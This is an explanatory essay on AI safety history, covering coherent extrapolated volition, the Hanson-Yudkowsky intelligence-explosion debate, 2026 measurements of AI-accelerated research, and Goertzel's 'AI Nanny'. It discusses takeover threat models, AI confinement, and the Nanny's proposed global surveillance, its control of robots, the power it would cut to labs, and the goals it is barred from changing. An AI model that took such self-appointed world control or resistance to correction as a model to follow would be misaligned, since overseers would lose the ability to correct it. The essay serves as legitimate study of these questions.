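Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, both then at the Singularity Institute, extended this argument to moral philosophy in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2012). They imagined a genie with unlimited power that takes every instruction literally, and asked which moral theory one could safely give it. If told that pleasure is good, the genie might convert all available matter into minds that feel pleasure and do nothing else. If told that suffering is bad, it could painlessly kill everyone. Unlike the genie,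 a person would interpret either principle in light of everything else people care about.

A philosopher could add exceptions to rule out these results, but each exception blocks only the loopholes that somebody has thought of, and the genie is better at finding loopholes. Muehlhauser and Helm's examples work best against principles that tell a machine to maximise something everywhere and for ever. An instruction to finish one calculation and stop gives the machine far fewer ways to cause a disaster. But it would do little to prevent someone else from building a more dangerous machine, which was part of what Yudkowsky wanted from a Friendly AI.

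### What coherent extrapolated volition means

Yudkowsky proposed that programmers tell the machine how to find out what people want, instead of listing it for them. He started with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there. In fact it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which he wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The machine predicts what people would want under four changes:

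- **If they knew more.** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone with another week to think might drop a complicated plan for a simple one.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. The machine would leave the murder out of his volition.
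- **If they had grown up further together.** People change their minds by living and arguing with others, so the machine should not predict what each of them would become alone in a cell.

The machine would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, and the programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's. Animals and future generations would matter only as far as living people's extrapolated wishes called for it. Answering questions about the essay, Yudkowsky said he was imagining a detailed model of each mind, though he thought a rougher prediction about the whole population might be enough. For example, the machine might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something.

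Yudkowsky used three measures for the quality of a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both if they got a banana and if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now, ranging from a wish they would readily agree with to one they would find incomprehensible.

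Wishes are coherent when many people share them clearly and few clearly oppose them. This differs from a majority vory vote because the strength and clarity of each preference also count. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but if a strong preference has a weight of 1 and a muddled one a weight of 0.1, the minority wins by 10 to 6.

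Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, that is a poor reason to make people eat it but a better reason to stop them from destroying all of it.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. Depending on what the extrapolated wishes turned out to be, it might first be replaced with some other machine, a constitution or nothing at all. Two days after writing the essay, he decided he had confused this starting point with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He now thought his rules about degrees of agreement belonged mainly in that description, since they might make a poor first version too hard to replace.

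### Should people eat meat?

Most people today eat meat, for example, while a minority thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. The machine would first correct both sides' factual mistakes about matters such as how much pigs suffer or whether people can stay healthy without meat. It would then work out what people would think once they had noticed their own inconsistencies, perhaps between how they treat dogs and how they treat pigs. It would include the wish some people already have to care more about animals. Finally, it would predict how herders, butchers, vegetarians and everyone else would influence one another over many years of discussion.

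The results in the table are invented. The responses follow the rules in Yudkowsky's essay.

| Proposal | Extrapolated wishes | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| End farming that causes severe suffering | 85 per cent clearly in favour, 5 per cent clearly against, the rest muddled | Prevents it, because the agreement is broad |
| Forbid all meat | 50 per cent in favour, 40 per cent against, many of them torn | Leaves the decision to people |
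| Redesign wild predators so that they need not kill | Distant future selves in favour, for reasons people today cannot follow | Does not act |

Animals have no vote in this process. The outcome also depends on how far the machine extrapolates. After fifty years of simulated discussion, people might still disagree about eating meat, while after five hundred they might nearly all agree to forbid it. The programmers would have to choose a stopping point, or a method for choosing one, before they knew which answer it would produce.

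### The safeguards

Yudkowsky argued that a young Friendly AI should never guess. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge would be looking at a distant future. Someone from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it over interracial marriage. Yudkowsky was sure that something in a good future would horrify people today.

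Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the project at any point before the final start, but not adjust its answers to suit themselves. If their first definition of humanity's wishes gave a terrible result, they could try another, up to about three in all. Choosing one of three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them four bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many attempts was incompetent.

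Yudkowsky worried most that only 20 per cent of humanity would turn out to be kind. The other 80 per cent could then agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or could vote to exclude the 20 per cent. He admitted that CEV as he understood it did not rule this out. One reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with this and worried that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky attributed the discomfort to a belief that some rights hold whatever the majority wants. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the first version, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, so the Last Judge would have to catch the disaster.

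For a similar reason, he rejected having the machine grant each person a separate wish. A collective decision can later give individuals full control over their own affairs, but a system of purely individual wishes has no way to revise the rules for how individuals affect one another. The programmers' decisions about infants, for example, would be permanent. His argument is strong if the first version really is temporary, but a bad enough first collective decision might leave nobody able to revise it.

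### Can anyone build it, and would people agree?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that advanced AI carried risks, but not that building it without a proof of friendliness would almost certainly end in disaster. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) reported that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this claim, so he had to piece one together himself. He doubted that anyone could prove the friendliness of machines that nobody yet knew how to design. He expected researchers to learn more by building and studying early systems.

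In a reply published with the 2012 reprint, the philosopher Colin Allen compared Yudkowsky's advice to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". The advice is sound, but it doesn't tell an engineer where to begin. Allen also noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although other researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines.

Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that his essay described what he wanted and not how to get it. He argued against learning by experiment because a system can pass every test while it is weak and then fail once it is powerful enough to do things it could not do during testing. This is a good reason not to rely on experiments alone, but it does not make a proof any easier to find, and a team that waited for one would probably lose the race to build the first machine.

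Even a perfect extrapolation might show that people want different things. Yudkowsky replied that "humanity does not want anything" would then be the correct answer, and the machine should fail harmlessly. He expected more agreement than critics did, because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes and because hatreds tend to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes cancelled out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes added up. But hatreds cancel only when they are mutual. If many groups despise the same small minority, their wishes add up too. A harmless failure would also leave other teams still working on machines without such safeguards.

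Another objection is that a few programmers would be deciding for everyone. Yudkowsky agreed that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". To test whether his choice was fair, he asked what advice he would give to members of al-Qaeda who were programming a superintelligence and were afraid of getting it wrong. He could not expect them to adopt his values any more than they could expect him to follow the Qur'an. The best advice either side could give was to include everybody and to extrapolate far enough to correct their own mistakes. The test works for people who doubt themselves and want a rule their enemies could accept, but someone certain of being right has no reason to follow that advice. Outsiders would also have to trust the team to build what it promised. Bostrom later took up the political side of this problem.

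### From building first to calling for a halt

In a 2013 Open Philanthropy *conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, while colleagues organised research workshops. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein turned these problems into a research agenda, later known as the agent foundations agenda. It covered how a machine should reason about a world that it is part of, how it should handle mathematical claims it cannot yet prove, how it could learn human values, and how to make it accept correction from its operators.

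One of its problems shows how difficult Yudkowsky's proof-checked self-improvement turned out to be. Suppose a machine acts only if it can prove in a formal system, *T*, that the action is good, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in general, it must prove that whatever *T* proves to be good really is good. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that *T* can prove "if *T* proves P, then P is true" only if *T* can already prove P. A consistent *T* therefore cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. The machine could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. MIRI's researchers found partial solutions, but none that engineers could use in a real system.

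Meanwhile, other laboratories made rapid progress with large neural networks. Their engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, rather than writing goals into the code as the early Friendly AI work assumed someone would. The system's resulting goals are hard to determine from those numbers. MIRI began a new line of research in 2017, kept most of it private, and acknowledged at the end of 2020 that it had made little progress.

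Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition* states that Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) outdated almost as soon as he had published the idea, but his remark in the essay is about confusing a starting point with a pleasant world, and he went on defending the central proposal. He later gave up the plan to use CEV first. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that it was far too complex for a first attempt at AGI, and he also saw serious problems with the alternative, a machine that simply accepts correction. He still treats CEV as a possible goal for a later machine, once people know how to give one any goal reliably.

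By then he no longer expected anyone to solve the problem in time. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI, which had hoped to build the first Friendly AI, now wanted nobody to build a superintelligence, at least for a long time. Its strategy for 2024 gave priority to persuading governments and the public, and it has since drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

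Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training a machine to behave well does not give it the goals its makers had in mind. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners that taste of sugar and contain almost no energy. A superintelligence might satisfy its own drives in ways just as far from what its makers intended, and people would get no second attempt. The book became a bestseller, and its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

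Reviewers who took the danger seriously still disputed the certainty in the book's title. Clara Collier, writing in *Asterisk*, objected that the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defends. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can test their systems, examine them from the inside and change the training when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such corrections will carry over to a machine far more capable than the ones people tested. If abilities grow gradually, developers will have many chances to find out whether the corrections carry over.

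## One project or the whole economy: the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky's plan to build a Friendly AI first makes sense only if one machine pulls far ahead of all the others. Hanson disputed that premise in late 2008, in a long exchange of posts with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

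Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 per cent.

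### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The firm plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to make the next, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

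The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people understood the new machines as well as Engelbart did, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI progress works the same way, a team working alone will fall behind that community.

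Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, so they were no smarter when they designed the next tool. An AI that improves its own design starts each new round of work with a better mind.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his account, the economy passes through a series of "growth modes", each with a steady exponential rate. A mode lasts for a very long time, until a faster one starts in a small sector and eventually takes over. The table gives his preferred version of the model.

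| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the mode before | Doublings while it dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | About 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times | More than 9.2 |

The figure for industry is the underlying speed of the new mode. The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he explained by saying it was in the middle of a slow transition.

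If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these ratios, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In the 2008 debate, Hanson put the doubling time at "a week to a month". An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67-million-fold in a year, so he too was predicting an explosion. He expected it to spread through the whole economy, as farming and industry had done.

The forecast is less precise than it looks. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponential curves, and its average error was 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the model he preferred. The simpler model allows a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The estimated growth rate for the hunting era depends heavily on two population estimates for dates more than 700,000 years ago. History may also not divide into distinct growth modes. In *A note on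 historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky points out that continuous acceleration could also explain why the modern period is so much faster than earlier ones. Hanson himself put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky objected that every economic growth rate in the series came from human brains running at the same speed. He saw no reason for the old pattern to hold if minds that think a million times faster took over the research.

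Yudkowsky distinguished between a process and the things it improves. Better cats don't make natural selection work any better, and better instruments don't change the brains of the scientists who invent them. In rare cases a product does change the process, as sex did in evolution and science did in human history, and progress speeds up. He argued that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would do this all the time.

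Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at a constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line. If its speed depends on how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. He expected an AI's progress to be either flat, if the AI was too weak to improve itself much, or explosive, if the AI was above some threshold.

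Hanson tested this idea against history. If changes to the process of improvement cause the great accelerations, human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three speed-ups were of similar size. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. He suggested that farming fed more people, whose surplus crops supported cities, where specialists invented writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next speed-up if such changes had not caused the earlier ones.

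Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange, since a theory that leaves out farming is a poor guide to economic history. But his argument does not refute Yudkowsky's simpler claim that much faster researchers would make faster progress.

In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast the dispute in economic terms. He asked how much additional ability results each time a mind reinvests some of its intellectual work in making a better mind. His main evidence was human evolution. Selection pressure on our ancestors was roughly constant, and each improvement in their brains does not seem to have taken far longer than the last, which suggests that returns did not fall steeply between ape and human.

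It is some evidence against a general law of steeply falling returns, but improvements may still get harder to find above the human level. Part of the gain may have come from language and culture, which let many brains share what they learned. That would fit Hanson's account at least as well as Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky did not claim to have measured the returns, and he presented the shape of the curve as an open research problem.

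### What there would be to govern

If Yudkowsky was right, the goals of one machine would determine almost everything, and laws about competition or property would last only as long as they served those goals. In Hanson's future, many machines have different owners and purposes, and none is strong enough to ignore the others. The outcome then depends on how they compete and trade, and whether they respect each other's property.

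Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. The gap stays small when competitors can copy one another, share technical standards, buy parts from each other or own shares in each other's firms. It grows when past winners find it easier to win again, or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. Hanson argued that anyone who fears a single dominant winner should encourage the conditions that keep the gap small. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself further. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

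Hanson preferred to protect people through law. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the inhabitants to respect their savings, not to share their tastes. But retirees are safe partly because the inhabitants depend on the same courts and expect to grow old themselves. Machines might honour contracts among themselves while ignoring those with people. Human courts would also be slow compared with the economy. If the economy doubled every two weeks, a year-long lawsuit would span 26 doublings.

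Hanson pressed the point again in a commentary on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter in *The Singularity Hypothesis* (2012). They had warned that superintelligent machines could have goals at odds with human ones. He replied that this was an old conflict between generations, made worse by accelerating change, and had little to do with the machines being artificial or even intelligent. As change speeds up, he argued, each generation differs more from its descendants and loses power to them sooner. The comparison helps explain why he did not want to stake everything on controlling one machine's values. But it may understate the danger, because children inherit human needs and emotions from their parents, whereas a machine could lack all of them.

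### How much progress a doubling of effort buys

Both forecasts depend on the percentage improvement that a given amount of research produces, which Solomonoff had assumed to be constant. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever put into it doubles. Efficiency is how much work the software can do on the same computers. Doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

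Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the total amount of research takes a year to double. The next doubling needs twice as much new work, but the researchers are now 2ʳ times as productive, so it takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ times as long. Each doubling is therefore faster than the last if *r* is above 1, and slower if *r* is below 1.

| Doubling of total research | Loop that speeds up (*r* = 1.5) | Loop that fades (*r* = 0.5) |
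|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| 5 | 3 months | 48 months |
| Total time | 34 months | 135 months |
| Gain in software efficiency | 181 times | 5.7 times |

The first doubling of research takes a year in both loops. By the end of that year, the software has become about 2.8 times as efficient in the loop that speeds up and 1.4 times in the loop that fades, so someone who measured efficiency could tell the loops apart early on. In the loop that speeds up, all the remaining doublings would fit into about seven more months if nothing else slowed them down.

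Yudkowsky compared the threshold to a nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom to split, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Critics see this sensitivity to small differences as a weakness in the forecasts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls the explosive growth in some economic models a trivial consequence of the value chosen for such a parameter.

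Falling returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) showed that research productivity has dropped sharply in many industries. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Assuming a doubling every two years, however, density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research than the last. This corresponds to an *r* of roughly 5. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, the loop would have sped up easily. But humans did the research on chips, and AI software may have very different returns.

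Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The writer Ramez Naam was more doubtful. He argued in *Where's the intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger for an explosion to occur.

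Experiments set another limit, because researchers have to test most ideas by training AI systems, which takes computing power. If a project needs ten days of thinking and programming and ten days of experiments, an AI that does the thinking and programming ten times faster cuts the total from 20 days to 11, making the project only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the experiments would still take ten days, so the project would be only twice as fast. Better methods may allow smaller experiments, and a company can buy more computers. But buying them makes the company dependent on chip factories, construction firms and power stations, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI involves the wider economy, as Hanson expected.

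### What the laboratories have measured

The debate's first direct evidence came in the mid-2020s, mostly from the companies building AI. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, though more code does not necessarily mean better AI.

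GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a later and more relevant figure from Anthropic, which reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If the AI's 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining work.

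OpenAI, its main rival, reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Help Net Security, a trade publication, noted that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The tasks were well defined, and human researchers still set the priorities. Both companies' figures show that AI can do more of the work, which a feedback loop requires, but not how much sooner the next model arrives.

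In May 2026 METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, because Anthropic's model at that time could not do the research in key areas. To measure the speed of progress, METR's staff then spent eleven weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

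METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The central estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

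METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the effects of the causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

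*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate improvement on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Some of the change may have had little to do with feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

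Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd recalls an earlier METR study in which programmers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's tasks, and a company can still spend most of its time waiting for experiments or a few hard decisions.

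METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would stop progress over the following year, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

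Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this situation. It is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from automation. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

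If the pace stayed doubled, Anthropic would make two years of progress every year, which is fast but steady. It would become an explosion only if the better models raised the pace again, and sooner each time. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's report covers one acceleration, so it cannot show whether the next will be larger or smaller. Many forecasters have still moved their dates earlier since it appeared. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a chance somewhat below 50 per cent that an AI able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027.

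### Which forecast came closer?

The METR findings favour Yudkowsky in one important respect, since AI seems to speed up the work of making better AI and a large part of the effect appears inside a single company. Anthropic resembles UberTool in some ways, because it develops new models using earlier ones that nobody outside the company can buy. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when one counts these unreleased models. One company could therefore pull ahead of the rest before the public noticed.

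Progress so far looks more like Hanson's forecast. Anthropic's models became useful gradually, over years, and the company sold them to customers long before they could do much research. It also relies on chips, data centres and customers' money. METR found that the models still work mainly as assistants to human researchers, which is closer to Engelbart's plan than to a machine rewriting itself alone. OpenAI reports similar progress, so the methods have not stayed with one team. The economy-wide growth Hanson forecast has not arrived, though, and output in 2026 is nowhere near doubling every few weeks.

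Neither man foresaw that the first powerful, general AI systems would be neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing and other data. Yudkowsky was thinking of hand-written code that depended on deep insights. Hanson expected emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, to come first. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that neural networks became powerful and general much sooner than he had argued to Hanson.

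Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated whether an intelligence explosion would come from one project or the whole economy. The current situation is in between, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced models. With so few, each company's machines need safe goals, and the companies also need rules for dealing with one another.

Hanson wanted information to leak so that no competitor could get far ahead. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement, saying that details of what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Publishing the details might keep the companies level but make all of them faster, while secrecy might slow the others down and leave one company with a growing lead.

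## Building a guardian to delay it: Goertzel's AI Nanny

The philosopher David Chalmers asked what might stop an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), he laid out the case for an explosion as a series of premises, so that a sceptic would have to say which one was false. The premises are that people will build human-level AI within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

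The last premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionally more intelligent machine. If every generation scores 10 per cent higher than the one before on some measure of intelligence, the score rises more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10 per cent but halves with each generation, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. Chalmers took diminishing returns seriously but was inclined to think defeaters were the greater obstacle.

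Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, meaning that a civilisation could cause an explosion but does not want to, or that some of its members prevent it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent an explosion, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the machines first.

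An AI somewhat more intelligent than people might also be reluctant to build successors because its designers made it that way, and it might stop others from building them. Goertzel proposed building such an AI.

Goertzel published the academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), in a symposium on Chalmers's article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The symposium, introduced by its guest editor, Awret (2012), drew 26 commentaries, which filled two issues. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about fifteen that favoured or were sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, and about ten that were sceptical.

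Only three of the 26 papers dealt mainly with what to do about an intelligence explosion. Hanson recommended law and contracts, as he had in his debate with Yudkowsky. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined ways to confine an AI, and wanted to keep it confined even if it seemed benign. Chalmers doubted that a benign AI should stay confined, because somebody would probably release an AI sooner or later and it would be better if the first one released were benign. The third proposal, Goertzel's, was aimed at whoever might release one.

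### What the nanny would do

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, a magazine article from the year before, describes a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and off. It would command a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the control systems of buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve its preset goals, which Goertzel sketched roughly as follows:

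- Do not change these goals, and do not increase your own intelligence quickly.
- Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of goods such as food, water and housing.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten your ability to carry out the other goals.
- Do nothing that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
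- Keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that you have misunderstood your goals.

Goertzel chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The AI Nanny would protect people and give them time to work out what kind of singularity they wanted and how to bring it about.

If a laboratory started work on a program that rewrites its own learning methods, the nanny might notice the engineers' messages and computer orders, judge that the program could outgrow it, and cut off the building's power. But if 70 per cent of humanity wanted the research to continue, the nanny's goal of preventing dangerous technology would conflict with its goal of respecting the majority. It would be a dictator if it never gave way to the majority, but it could not protect people from a popular mistake if it always did. Goertzel's sketch does not rank the two goals.

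### The five premises

Goertzel based his argument on five premises. He called the first four empirical and thought them likely but not certain, and he called the fifth a value judgement.

1. Nobody can in practice halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
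4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology with a predictably high chance of launching a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

These premises explain why Goertzel rejected the other plans. If the United States gave up AI as Joy wished, he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He doubted that anyone could enforce Kurzweil's narrower bans without an AI Nanny. He thought Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would solve the problem, but it seemed to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science.

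Goertzel concluded that trying to build a nanny is probably a good idea. This does not quite follow from his five premises, because they do not cover how likely the nanny is to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a good future without a nanny, a 90 per cent chance with one that works, and no chance with one that fails. If *p* is the probability that the nanny works, building it is the better choice only when 0.9*p* is greater than 0.5, so *p* must be above about 56 per cent. Someone could accept all five premises, put *p* at 30 per cent, and reasonably decide against building it.

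Goertzel disliked the idea himself. He described himself as a rebel who hated bosses, and compared the nanny to government, which he also found odious but necessary. He called the article a "call to brains", meaning he wanted people to study the idea and look for better ones.

### Is a nanny easier to build?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Goertzel argued that keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself raises hard philosophical and technical problems, and that creating something vastly more intelligent than ourselves will always involve uncertainty. A nanny would be a very large engineering project, but he thought people could complete it in a couple of decades if they worked as hard as the Manhattan Project's scientists did.

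Muehlhauser and Salamon disagreed. According to LessWrong's entry on Nanny AI, they suggested that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. LessWrong is a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The table compares the two tasks in more detail than either side did.

| Problem | Self-improving Friendly AI | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| State the goals precisely enough | Necessary | Necessary |
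| Make the machine pursue those goals and no others | Necessary | Necessary |
| Let people correct a mistake in the goals | Necessary | Necessary |
| Keep the goals intact through many rewrites | Necessary | Mostly avoidable, since the nanny changes slowly |
| Predict what people would want | Necessary under CEV, after long reflection | Necessary, but only for what a strong majority would oppose |
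| Give up power at the right time | Depends on what people want | Necessary |

The nanny avoids the problem that Yudkowsky's colleagues found difficult in their work on machines that must trust their successors. It also needs a much shallower prediction of human wishes than coherent extrapolated volition does. But a machine that controls the world's robots can cause a catastrophe without improving itself, so most of the danger remains if its makers get the first two rows of the table wrong.

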